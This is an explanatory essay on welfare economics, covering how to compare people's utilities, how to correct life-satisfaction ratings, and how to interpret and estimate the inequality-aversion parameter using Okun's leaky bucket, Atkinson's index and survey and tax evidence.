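Harsanyi proposed that we compare people by asking what it would be like to be each of them. An extended preference ranks combinations of a person and a situation, such as being Ana in option B or being Ben in option A. The judge has to imagine having Ana's tastes as well as her circumstances. If the judge ranks being Ben in option A above being Ana in option A, that is a comparison of their utility levels. If the judge also ranks lotteries over such positions, we can compare gains and losses too.

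This works only if everyone has the same extended preferences, and Fleurbaey and Zuber note that philosophers and economists have disputed that assumption. Harsanyi argued that people's preferences differ because of their biology and experiences, so if the description of a position includes all these causes, nothing remains to make two judges disagree. But a judge's own history still affects how they judge Ana's position, however fully we describe her history. A monk and a banker could know everything about Ana's life and still disagree about how good it would be to live it.

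Such disagreements can change which option wins. Suppose one judge accepts the utilities in the example and another thinks Ana's gains are twice as large. For the second judge, the totals are 22, 23 and 21, so B wins instead of A. Averaging the judges' opinions would require putting their utilities on one scale, which is the original problem. The method is still useful when judges broadly agree, as they would about the kindergarten children.

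### Measuring well-being in money

Adler and Decancq describe a different approach, which needs only each person's ranking of the lives they might lead. We choose a reference situation and ask how much money would make a person as well off there as they are now. Equivalent income uses a reference level of things money can't easily buy, such as good health. A money metric is the smallest budget that, at reference prices, would leave the person as satisfied as they are now.

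Suppose Ana earns $30,000 in poor health and thinks this is as good as earning $20,000 in full health. With full health as the reference, her equivalent income is $20,000. Equivalent incomes form a common ratio scale with no negative values, so we can use them with any rule that needs such a scale, including the isoelastic rules if all the incomes are positive.

However, the comparison can depend on the reference. Suppose Ben earns $22,000 in full health and thinks this is as good as earning $24,000 in poor health. He is then better off than Ana if the reference is full health ($22,000 to $20,000), but worse off if it is poor health ($24,000 to $30,000). Both references are consistent with what Ana and Ben prefer for themselves, so we can't use those preferences to choose between them. Full health seems the more natural choice, because two healthy people with the same income look about equally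 well off, but this is an ethical judgment.

The approach also ignores attitudes to risk. If two people have the same attributes and rank lives in the same order, it counts them as equally well off, even if one would accept gambles that the other would refuse. Adler and Decancq contrast it with methods based on preferences between lotteries, where this difference can matter.

### Looking for a common unit

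Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when it makes sense to treat people's utilities as having a common unit at all. They look for something outside people's minds that could serve as a measuring stick. It has to be a change to outcomes that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences and that can be made in larger or smaller amounts. If φₜ(x) is outcome x after t units of this change, the change is a common unit when

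uₛ(φₜ(x)) = uₛ(x) + t

for every person s, every outcome x and every feasible amount t. For example, if each person's utility is the number of loaves of bread they have plus some function of their housing, one more loaf always adds 1, for everyone.

Not every set of utilities has a common unit. If two people have the same preferences but one person's utilities are the squares of the other's, no change can always raise both by the same amount. When people's interests are directly opposed, no way of assigning utilities gives them a common unit. Ana's and Ben's utilities add up to 10 in each of options A, B and C, so no change in the options' probabilities can benefit both. Caradonna and Raines prove that, apart from some irregular cases, utilities that vary smoothly have a common unit exactly when, at every outcome, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate.

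They also prove that if a planner uses only the comparisons that the common unit allows and otherwise satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, including anonymity and strong Pareto, the planner must add up the utilities. The older theorem that singles out the utilitarian sum assumes comparable units, and this one gives conditions under which that assumption is justified.

Several seemingly competing rules then differ only in the unit they treat as worth the same to everyone. Suppose people are choosing between lotteries over sums of money, and everyone prefers more to less. One possible unit is a shift of probability from the smallest prize to the largest. Summing utilities measured in this unit gives relative utilitarianism. Other shifts that everyone welcomes also give weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi defended, with weights that depend on the shift. Another possible unit takes probability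 from the smallest prize and raises the probabilities of all the other prizes by the same percentage. This multiplies everyone's utility, measured from the smallest prize, by the same factor. It therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm of everyone's utility, and summing the logarithms gives Nash welfare. Caradonna and Raines show that these units and mixtures of them are the only ones available if people's preferences are varied enough.

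Usually more than one unit qualifies, and the choice between them can decide which option is best. For example, shifting probability from D to C benefits everyone, and if we use this shift as the unit, C has the highest total. Shifting probability from an even mixture of D and E to C also benefits everyone, but with that shift as the unit, A has the highest total. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations. They also don't claim that the resulting utilities measure what people feel, so Jevons's doubt remains.

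Caradonna and Raines apply the theory to a tax on one of two goods. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first good. Both goods cost 1, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either. The unit of utility they choose is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. Each household's loss is then its budget share for the taxed good times the percentage rise in the price. The shares add up to 1.5 for each good, but the price of the second has to rise more because households buy less of it. The total loss is 0.65 if the government taxes the first good and 0.88 if it taxes the second, so it should tax the first.

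Adding up money metrics reverses this choice. With reference prices of 2 for the first good and 1 for the second, the losses are 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second. Caradonna and Raines show that these money metrics have no common unit, so their sum has no clear meaning. They cite Samuelson, who in 1974 called summing money metrics a "perversion".

The example is a good warning about money metrics, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. If we swap the reference prices, the losses become 1.21 and 1.44, and taxing the first good is also better by the money metrics. More importantly, the same households have other common units. One is a fixed increase in the square root of a household's consumption of the second good. In this unit the losses are 0.75 and 0.66, so a utilitarian would tax the second good, the same choice as under the rejected money metrics.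 The third household cares little about the second good, so making up for a given loss takes a lot of that good, and the household's losses look large in this unit. The theory rules out some sums as meaningless, but it doesn't determine which good the government should tax.

### Correcting life-satisfaction ratings

We can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives instead of inferring their well-being from their choices. But one person's 70 out of 100 may be another's 80. Benjamin and colleagues measure such differences with calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone. If two people look at the same gray circle and one rates its darkness at 50 and the other at 65, they are probably using the scale differently.

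Their survey ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 people who completed it, 3,358 answered the main demographic questions and passed the quality checks. They rated 33 aspects of their own well-being on a slider from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were visual, about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. For the other nine, they rated descriptions of situations, such as having a better or worse memory.

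People who gave higher ratings to the visual questions also tended to give higher ratings to their own lives. The correlation was weak, at 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with anyone's well-being, so it still suggests that people's habits in using the scale affect their answers. The correlation between ratings of the described situations and people's ratings of their own lives was 0.39, though part of this may reflect people filling in missing details from their own lives.

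Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habits with two numbers, a shifter α and a stretcher β. Leaving aside random errors,

rating = 60 + α + β(w − 60),

where w is the rating that respondents would on average give to the same state. The 60 is a rounded estimate of the point around which people's use of the scale differs. Someone with α = 8 and β = 0.6 would rate a state at 80 if the average rating for it was 80, but would give 56 to a state with an average rating of 40. The standard deviation of the shifter was about 7.9 points, and 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6, which means that people differ a lot in how much of the scale they use.

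As a test, respondents also rated their height from 0 to 100 and gave it in feet and inches. If the two measures differed only because people use scales differently and make random errors in their ratings, the standardized regression coefficient of one on the other would be 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as income, religiosity and marriage, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. It also reduced the variance of well-being, a measure of inequality, by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random errors and the rest from adjusting for differences in scale use. Anyone who puts uncorrected ratings into an inequality-averse welfare function is therefore likely to count random error as inequality.

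A social welfare function also requires each person's utility. Eighteen questions are too few to correct individual ratings reliably, so the method estimates averages, variances and relationships between variables for whole groups. The average is enough for a utilitarian comparing policies that affect the same number of people, but a rule based only on the worst-off person's utility requires an estimate for that person.

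The correction also depends on people using the scale the same way for their own lives as for the calibration questions. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. They also acknowledge that people may weigh the parts of their lives differently when rating life satisfaction, in which case two people might disagree about which of two lives deserves the higher rating.

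Even a perfect correction would only convert everyone's ratings to the average respondent's scale, whose steps may not be equal. If it takes a bigger improvement to get from 80 to 90 than from 40 to 50, the corrected ratings will show who is better off but will understate gains to people who are already doing well. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people's use of the scale departed only mildly from a straight line. It then re-estimates more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers, allowing for departures of this size. Whether a factor raised or lowered well-being hardly ever changed, but estimates of the relative sizes of effects, which a utilitarian sum depends on, became unreliable.

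Some people round their answers to a few of the available numbers, which causes a further error that a shifter and a stretcher do not capture. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. As a result, studies have underestimated how much extra income adds to life satisfaction.

Caspar Kaiser's *Evaluation 1* of the calibration study (2025) calls the method a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. It appeared in The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of working papers. The other evaluator, Alberto Prati, points out that most large surveys have room for only two or three calibration questions and that it isn't clear how well the correction works with so few. Benjamin and colleagues are preparing a revised version with data from a large representative sample of Americans.

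### Exaggerating to get one's way

So far we have assumed that people answer honestly. If they know that a planner will add up the utilities they report, they have a reason to overstate them. Suppose Ana multiplies hers by 5 and reports 5, 20 and 25. The totals become 25 for A, 35 for B and 36 for C, so the planner chooses C instead of A, and Ana's true utility rises from 1 to 5. Ben can respond by multiplying his utilities by 10, which makes the totals 106, 89 and 81, so the planner chooses A again. Both can keep raising their numbers without limit, and the result depends on who is willing to report the largest ones.

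One reason to normalize, given in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that nobody can then outweigh the others just by reporting enormous utilities. The zero-to-one rule turns Ana's inflated report back into 0, 0.75 and 1. Nash welfare has the same advantage because it doesn't need a common unit.

People can still misreport how their options compare with one another. When D is on the menu, honest reports give C the highest total, 2.91, although Ben would prefer A. Suppose Ben claims that B and C are just as bad for him as D, so that his normalized utilities are 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The totals become 2.00 for A, 1.73 for B and 1.95 for C. The planner chooses A, and Ben's true utility rises from 5 to 9. Ana could get C without lying, because under the zero-to-one rule she only has to propose D, which nobody wants.

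This weakness extends beyond normalization. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule can select any of three or more options, allows people to have any preferences and leaves nothing to chance, then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Calibration questions don't solve the problem, because they reveal only the habits people bring to every question. Someone who rates the gray circles normally but exaggerates their own misery would look like an unhappy person with ordinary habits. Real choices are harder to fake, because Ana has to live with what she chooses, but as Jevons saw, they can't show whether something matters more to her than to Ben.

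## Reading the inequality-aversion parameter

Suppose we have measured the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chloe, all positive, on a common scale with a meaningful zero. We can then use any isoelastic rule, which adds up u^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for everyone, or log u if γ = 1. Someone still has to choose γ, and few people have an opinion on whether it should be 1 or 2 until they see what each value would commit them to.

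### How much a small gain counts

Under an isoelastic rule, a small gain to a person at utility u adds u^(−γ) times the size of the gain to the score. For a given γ, the relative weight on two people's gains therefore depends only on the ratio of their utilities. If Ana has half of Ben's utility, a small gain to her counts 2^γ times as much as an equal gain to him, or twice as much at γ = 1 and four times as much at γ = 2. In option A, Ben has nine times Ana's utility, so her gains count 9 times as much at γ = 1 and 81 times as much at γ = 2. A value of γ that seems moderate when two people's utilities are close can therefore be extreme when they are far apart.

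When γ = 1, a 1% increase in anyone's utility adds the same amount to the score, however well off they are. When γ is below 1, a 1% gain adds more if it goes to the better-off person, and when γ is above 1, it adds more if it goes to the worse-off person.

### The leaky bucket

The economist Arthur Okun turned these weights into a question about money. In his 1975 example, as described in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017), one family earns $45,000 and four families earn $5,000 each. The government could take $4,000 from the rich family to give each poor family $1,000, but some of the money would leak out through administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile, and told readers, "Your answer cannot be right or wrong" (reprinted in The Incidental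 Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*). His own limit was 60%, at which each poor family would receive $400.

If we apply an isoelastic rule to incomes, the largest acceptable leak in a small transfer is 1 − (poorer income/richer income)^γ. For example, if a dollar counts four times as much for the recipient as for the donor, the transfer is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the money arrives.

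| γ | Weight on a person with half as much | Largest leak, donor twice as rich | Donor five times as rich | Donor ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 29% | 55% | 68% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Okun's rich family earned nine times as much as each poor one, so his answer implies that 9^γ = 2.5, or a γ of about 0.42. Gaspar and colleagues allow for the size of the transfer and get 0.43.

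The table applies only to small transfers. As money moves, the gap between donor and recipient narrows and the acceptable leak shrinks. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, warn that this can mislead people who are choosing γ. At γ = 2, a donor with 6 could lose 4 cents for each cent that reaches a recipient with 3, a leak of 75%. If the transfer continues until the two are equal, the largest acceptable leak leaves each with 4, because 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/4 + 1/4. The donor has then given up 2 and the recipient has gained 1, so the leak over the whole transfer is 50%. Someone who finds a 75% leak outrageous but a 50% leak reasonable may therefore be rejecting and accepting the same γ.

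### How far one person can fall for another's sake

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different question. Ana and Ben start at the same level, and Ben can gain any amount, but only if Ana loses something. How much could Ana lose before no gain to Ben would make up for it?

If Ana and another person start at the same level and γ is above 1, no gain to the other person can justify Ana falling below 2^(1/(1−γ)) times that level. If both start at 10, her floor is 5 at γ = 2 and about 7.1 at γ = 3. There is no such floor when γ is 1 or less. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find the lack of a floor hard to defend, and note that values of 0.5 and 1 are common in applied work on inequality.

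Their objection is much stronger against γ = 0.5 than against γ = 1. At γ = 0.5 the rule adds square roots, so (0, 40) is as good as (10, 10), and quadrupling Ben's level makes up for Ana losing everything. At γ = 1, if Ana's level fell to a hundredth of what it was, Ben's would have to rise a hundredfold to make up for it, and no finite gain to Ben could make up for Ana losing everything.

The floor also gets lower as more people benefit. With two beneficiaries the fraction is 3^(1/(1−γ)), and in a society of n people where everyone else gains it is n^(1/(1−γ)). At γ = 2, Ana keeps at least half of what she has if only Ben gains, but she could fall to a thousandth of it if 999 others gain enough. A finite γ above 1 therefore gives a person little protection when very many others gain.

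These results show which ethical position each range of γ expresses:

| γ | Position |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Priority to the better off, which violates Pigou–Dalton |
| 0 | Utilitarianism: equal gains count equally |
| Between 0 and 1 | Weak priority to the worse off: a large enough finite gain to one person can justify taking everything from another |
| 1 | Nash welfare: equal percentage gains count equally |
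| Above 1 | Strong priority to the worse off: in a given population, nobody may fall below some fraction of their starting level, however much others gain |
| Rising without limit | Approaches absolute priority for the worst off |

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) associate an inequality-aversion parameter of zero with Jeremy Bentham and one of infinity with Rawls, although Rawls's principle is about primary goods.

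### The equally distributed equivalent

We can also express inequality aversion as a price. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For an isoelastic rule, it is

(the mean of u^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)),

or the geometric mean if γ = 1. In option B, for example, the utilities are 4, 6 and 9. Their product is 216, and the cube root of 216 is 6, so at γ = 1 option B is exactly as good as giving everyone 6.

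Atkinson's index is the share of the mean that we could give up in return for perfect equality without making the outcome worse:

1 − (equally distributed equivalent)/(mean).

| Option | Mean | Equivalent at γ = 1 | Atkinson's index at γ = 1 | Equivalent at γ = 4 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 4.63 | 34% | 1.44 | 1 |
| B | 6.33 | 6.00 | 5% | 5.18 | 4 |
| C | 5.33 | 5.31 | 0.4% | 5.26 | 5 |

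As γ rises from zero, the equivalent falls from the mean towards the lowest utility. The option with the highest equivalent always ranks first under the isoelastic rule, but the equivalents are easier to interpret than the rule's scores. At γ = 1, choosing B over A lowers average utility by 0.67 but raises the equivalent by 1.37 per person.

The index alone is a poor guide to which outcome is better. C has the lowest index, but B is better at γ = 1 because its mean is higher. In option A, bringing everyone down to Ana's level would cut the index from 34% to zero.

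Atkinson introduced the index for incomes, where the equivalent is an amount of money. d'Aspremont defines it for utilities and notes that it then needs a ratio scale. If we multiply all the utilities by 10, the equivalent rises tenfold and the index stays the same. But if we add 10 to everyone's utility in option A, the index falls from 34% to less than 4%. Any percentage reported for inequality of well-being therefore depends on where we set the zero of utility.

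### Money and well-being

Okun's question was about dollars, and there are two reasons to want a dollar to go to a poor family rather than a rich one. It probably does the poor family more good, and we may also think that a given amount of good matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. A single inequality-aversion parameter applied to incomes combines the two reasons.

To separate them, suppose that a person with income c has utility c^(1−η)/(1−η), where η (eta) is between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly extra money loses its value. We then apply an isoelastic rule with parameter γ to these utilities. An extra dollar raises utility by c^(−η), and each unit of utility has weight u^(−γ). Since u is proportional to c^(1−η), the weight on the dollar is proportional to

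c^(−η) × c^(−γ(1−η)) = c^−(η + γ(1−η)).

The combined aversion to income inequality is therefore η + γ(1−η). This is less than η + γ because, when extra money loses its value quickly, people's utilities are closer together than their incomes, which leaves less inequality for γ to apply to.

If η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the combined figure is 1. Each person's utility is 2√c, and the rule adds up log(2√c), which equals log 2 + ½ log c. If instead η = 1 and γ = 0, each person's utility is log c, and the rule adds these utilities up unchanged. The two sums rank all income distributions the same way. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, calls such interpretations "policy-equivalent".

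The difference still matters, because η is a fact about people and γ is a value judgment. Kaplow (2008), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, criticizes the economist Nicholas Stern for preferring a combined figure of 2 without saying where it comes from. That figure would mean that utilitarianism isn't egalitarian enough if money hardly lost its value as people got richer, but too egalitarian if η turned out to be above 2. Anyone who fixes the combined figure in advance has to change their ethics whenever the estimate of η changes, and nobody should have to do so for that reason.

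Okun's answer shows how easily the two can be confused. His 0.43 expresses priority to people with low well-being only if η is below 0.43. If η is 0.5, his figure implies a γ slightly below zero. A utilitarian who thinks η is 1 would accept a leak of 89%. Okun may have had other reasons for his limit, such as a belief that people are entitled to some of what they earn. But we can't apply a figure given for incomes to utilities.

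The two interpretations also lead to different choices about anything other than money. Suppose two officials agree about every income tax, but one assumes η = 0.5 and γ = 1 while the other assumes η = 1 and γ = 0. A hospital can treat only one of two patients. The officials agree that treatment would do either patient the same amount of good, and that one patient is five times as well off as the other. The official with γ = 0 has no preference, while the official with γ = 1 thinks treating the worse-off patient matters about five times as much.

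Kaplow's general formula also covers other utility functions. It multiplies γ by the percentage by which utility rises when income rises by 1%. If utility is the logarithm of income in dollars, an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $100,000. Their utilities are about 9.2 and 11.5, so setting γ at 1 makes the poorer person's extra dollar count only 12.5 times as much as the richer person's, up from 10. If we measure income in thousands of dollars, the utilities become 2.3 and 4.6, and the dollar counts 20 times as much. In tens of thousands, the poorer person has a utility of zero and the weight on their gains is infinite.

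Changing the unit of income in this way changes the income at which utility is zero, from $1 to $1,000 to $10,000. Kaplow thinks of zero as the level below which life would not be worth living, and suggests we could look for evidence of it in how people behave when their lives are at risk. That would be difficult, but without such evidence we can't say how much γ adds to the case for redistributing income.

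The simple formula fails when η is above 1, which many economists think likely. All utilities are then negative, and setting both η and γ at 2 gives a combined figure of zero, as if inequality didn't matter. One remedy is to add a constant, so that utility is positive above some low income. With η = 2, for example, utility could be 1 − 1/c, where c is a multiple of the income at which utility is zero. An extra dollar does four times as much good at c = 2 as at c = 4, and setting γ at 1 raises that ratio to 6. Between c = 20 and c = 40, the same change raises the ratio only from 4 to 4.1. So among people who are reasonably comfortable, the case for redistribution depends mainly on η, and utilitarians and moderate prioritarians have little to disagree about unless some people are close to destitution.

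### Proportional gaps and absolute gaps

Any value of γ in the isoelastic rule expresses aversion to proportional gaps. Under the Kolm–Pollak rule, which adds up −e^(−γu), γ expresses aversion to absolute gaps. We can calculate an equally distributed equivalent for this rule too, but the natural measure of inequality is then an amount, the mean minus the equivalent. Option B shows the contrast:

| Utilities | Mean | Share given up (isoelastic, γ = 1) | Amount given up (Kolm–Pollak, γ = 0.5) |
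|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6, 9) | 6.33 | 5% | 0.88 |
| Everyone twice as well off: (8, 12, 18) | 12.67 | 5% | 2.74 |
| Everyone better off by 10: (14, 16, 19) | 16.33 | 0.8% | 0.88 |

Ebert (1997) reports in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* that Kolm called the relative view "rightist" and the absolute view "leftist". The French radicals who objected to equal percentage pay rises in 1968 took the absolute view. On intermediate views, inequality stays the same if the better-off person gains more than the worse-off person in absolute terms but less in percentage terms. Ebert also reports that none of these views won general agreement in questionnaires. Some respondents held the relative view for low incomes and the absolute view for high ones, or the reverse.

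The absolute view puts a strange limit on how much one person can lose for another's sake. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that under a Kolm–Pollak rule, this limit is log 2 divided by γ, whatever the person's income. At γ = 0.5 this is about 1.4, so a person with an income of 100 keeps at least 98.6, while a person with an income of 1 can lose all of it. Under an isoelastic rule with γ = 2, both keep at least half. Fleurbaey and Zambrano would rather protect a larger share for the poor, so they propose a rule that applies the isoelastic formula to log(u/c), where c is now a minimum level that nobody may fall below. With c = 1 and γ = 2, a person at 4 keeps at least 2, and a person at 100 keeps at least 10. However, someone has to choose c, and the rule can't rank outcomes in which anyone is below it.

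Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject constant aversion to proportional gaps for a different reason. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster many switch to saving as many lives as possible. Echenique and colleagues therefore let inequality aversion depend on how well off society is. In a simple version, utilities are chances of survival and the value v of an outcome solves

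v = (1 − v) × mean + v × lowest.

Survival chances of 0.4 and 0.8 are then as good as 0.5 for both patients, so we would give up 17% of the mean chance to make the two equal. If we halve both chances, the equally good shared chance is about 0.27, and we would give up only 9%. Echenique and colleagues also describe rules that do the opposite, giving the worst off more priority in a crisis.

However, triage is weaker evidence for a changing γ than it looks. In the ventilator example, a crisis leaves too few machines to treat all of the weakest patients, so the lowest survival chance is the same whoever gets them. A rule with fixed weights on the mean and the lowest survival chance would therefore also send the machines to the patients who would benefit most. When there are almost enough machines for everyone, the same rule would treat the weakest first. Hospitals might therefore change whom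 they treat in a disaster without becoming less averse to inequality.

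## Finding a defensible value for inequality aversion

Once we know what each value of γ implies, we still have to choose one. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the isoelastic rule chooses option A if γ is below about 0.39, B if it is between about 0.39 and 3.6, and C if it is higher. Researchers who have measured people's aversion to inequality report central estimates from below 0.2 to above 27, so published estimates could support any of the three options. Nearly all of them also measure aversion to inequality in money or health, not in utility.

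### Questions about money

In *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999) turned Okun's leaky bucket into a questionnaire for groups of students in Australia and Israel. The median inequality aversion parameter was between 0.1 and 0.2, as Pirttilä and Uusitalo report in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007). Someone with a parameter of 0.15 would reject a transfer to one person from another ten times as rich if more than 29% of the money leaked out. Amiel and colleagues also found that a rank-weighted rule based on the Gini measure generally fitted the answers better than rules with constant aversion. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objects that the design forced students to behave as if they favored inequality, so the low figure may partly result from the method.

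Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked two questions in a survey sent to a random sample of 3,000 Finns in 2006, and 45% replied. In the first, they proposed a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800, and stated how much of each €100 taken would reach the recipients. In the second, they asked people to choose between a wage distribution close to Finland's actual one and a less equal one with a higher average. Each respondent saw one version of each question, with the numbers set so that someone with an inequality aversion parameter of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 would be indifferent.

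| Parameter tested | Amount arriving from €100 | For the transfer | Against it | For the more equal wages | For the higher, less equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6% | 36.3% | 71.7% | 8.2% |
| 1 | €25 | 28.6% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 18.7% |

The rest could not say. Opponents of the transfer outnumbered supporters in every version, which puts median inequality aversion below 0.5. But the median is above 3 if it is inferred from the wage question, where more people chose the more equal wages in every version. Most people rejected the less equal wages even in the last version, where a low earner would have received €30 a month less, a middle earner €240 more and a high earner €860 more.

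Neither figure looks like a stable measure of Finnish values. Support for the transfer fell only from 30% to 24% as the amount received fell from €50 to €1.50, so most respondents were probably judging the policy itself rather than how much money was lost. Of those who opposed the transfer, 63% preferred the more equal wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may favor fair pay but object to unconditional transfers to those who aren't working.

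Experiments with real money support that explanation. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden had Americans and Norwegians decide whether to redistribute earnings between pairs of workers who had done a job. Participants accepted much more inequality when it reflected the workers' productivity than when it came from luck, and its source mattered more to them than the cost of redistributing. The isoelastic rule uses only how much each person ends up with, so no single γ can describe such choices, and a γ fitted to them would partly measure beliefs about who deserves what.

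Another method tries to remove self-interest by having people choose between societies without knowing their own place in them. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) offered Swedish students choices between imagined societies and between lotteries, and found a median relative risk aversion between 2 and 3. But relative risk aversion is the isoelastic parameter applied to one person's uncertain income, and a student who picks the more equal society may only want to avoid the risk of being poor.

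Carlsson and colleagues found that most students would also give something up to live in a more equal society, so risk wasn't the students' only concern. Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos (2019) note that people who dislike risk also tend to dislike inequality, which makes the two attitudes hard to separate. If we take risk aversion as a measure of how quickly extra money loses value to a person, the median of 2 to 3 is an estimate of η, and we still need a value for γ.

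### Questions about health

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, asked people to choose between two health programmes. The poorest fifth of people in England could expect 62 years of life in full health, and the richest fifth 74. Programme A would add 3 years for the poorest fifth and 7 for the richest. Programme B would add 8 for the poorest and 3 for the richest. Over seven questions, the researchers lowered Programme B's gain for the poorest from 8 years to 2. The point at which a respondent switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up for a smaller gap between rich and poor.

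Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, used the same numbers with Dutch adults and give the parameter that each switching point implies:

| Gain to the worse-off group that makes B as good as A | Years given up, both groups together | Parameter | Weight on a small gain to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
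| 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |

The median Dutch respondent is in the third row and the median English respondent in the fourth. Only one year of health separates the answers behind their very different parameters, 5.36 and 10.95. If the English median had moved by another half-year, the parameter would have been infinite. Similar studies have produced medians of 3.52 in Norway, 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia, while the median Canadian's answers fit no value of the parameter. Differences in wording and screening may account for part of this variation, according to the Dutch study.

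The medians also hide a wide spread of opinion, as a comparison with a US survey by Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, shows:

| | England | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents analyzed | 244 | 472 of 1,101 | 440 of 965 |
| Median parameter | 10.95 | 5.36 | 9.1 |
| Favor the better-off | 15.6% | 3.3% | 32.7% |
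| Maximize total health | 2.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Give the worse-off extra weight, within limits | 51.0% | 73.1% | 20.7% |
| Count only the worst-off | 3.6% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Strict egalitarian | 27.0% | 13.8% | 40.9% |

Strict egalitarians preferred programme B even when it gave the better-off group less and the worse-off group no more. No rule that satisfies the strong Pareto principle can represent that choice.

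In the American sample, 286 of the 440 people chose the same programme in all seven questions. Some of them may hold extreme views, but repeating an answer is also the quickest way to finish a difficult survey. The Dutch results make the second explanation more likely. Among respondents who did badly on checks of comprehension, consistency and speed, 19.8% of classifiable answers were of the most extreme egalitarian kind, compared with 4.9% among those who did best.

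Self-interest also affects some answers. Dutch respondents classed as selfish were more averse to inequality if they felt closer to the worse-off group than to the better-off one. Such feelings made no difference among those classed as altruists.

Survey answers could also reflect concern for the poor rather than for the sick, because the group in worse health is usually poorer too. The Dutch team therefore asked the questions first about anonymous groups and then about rich and poor ones. The median was the same both times, though 31% of respondents gave the group in worse health more priority once they knew it was poor, and 18% gave it less.

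Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, instead asked 337 people in the UK to move sliders to divide resources among three anonymous individuals. The same resources produced more health for some individuals than for others, so helping the least healthy could reduce total health. The analysis allowed for random mistakes, which the switching-point method treats as real preferences. Fitting a single inequality-aversion parameter to everyone's choices gave 1.4, while fitting one to each person's choices gave a median of 3.2.

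That difference can change a decision. In a simulation, one policy produced an average of 68.9 years of health and another 68.5 with less inequality. With a parameter of 1.4, the first policy was better, but 51.3% of participants had parameters that favored the second. Even with perfect data on everyone's values, we would need a rule for combining them. An average can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health* reports that nearly half of a public sample had very low aversion to health inequality and nearly half had very high aversion.

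### Values inferred from taxes

Economists can work out which values would justify what a government already does, instead of asking people for theirs. Suppose that giving low earners a dollar through the tax system costs the government $1.10, because some of them work less as a result. Giving high earners a dollar costs only $0.65, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more and pay part of the money back in tax. Taking a dollar from high earners would then raise $0.65, enough to give low earners $0.59. If the government thinks the present amount of redistribution is exactly right, it must value those 59 cents as much as the dollar, so it counts a dollar to low earners about 1.7 times as much as a dollar to high earners. This method assumes that the policy is optimal and works backwards to the values, which economists call inverse-optimum weights.

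Nathaniel Hendren's *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020) estimated from US tax returns that a dollar to the poor counts 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. If the rich earn ten times as much as the poor, this implies an inequality-aversion parameter of only 0.2 to 0.3. Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl applied the same method to US taxes from 1979 to 2010. They concluded in 2016 that their results either undermine the method as a guide to what is right or cast doubt on assumptions economists routinely make when evaluating welfare.

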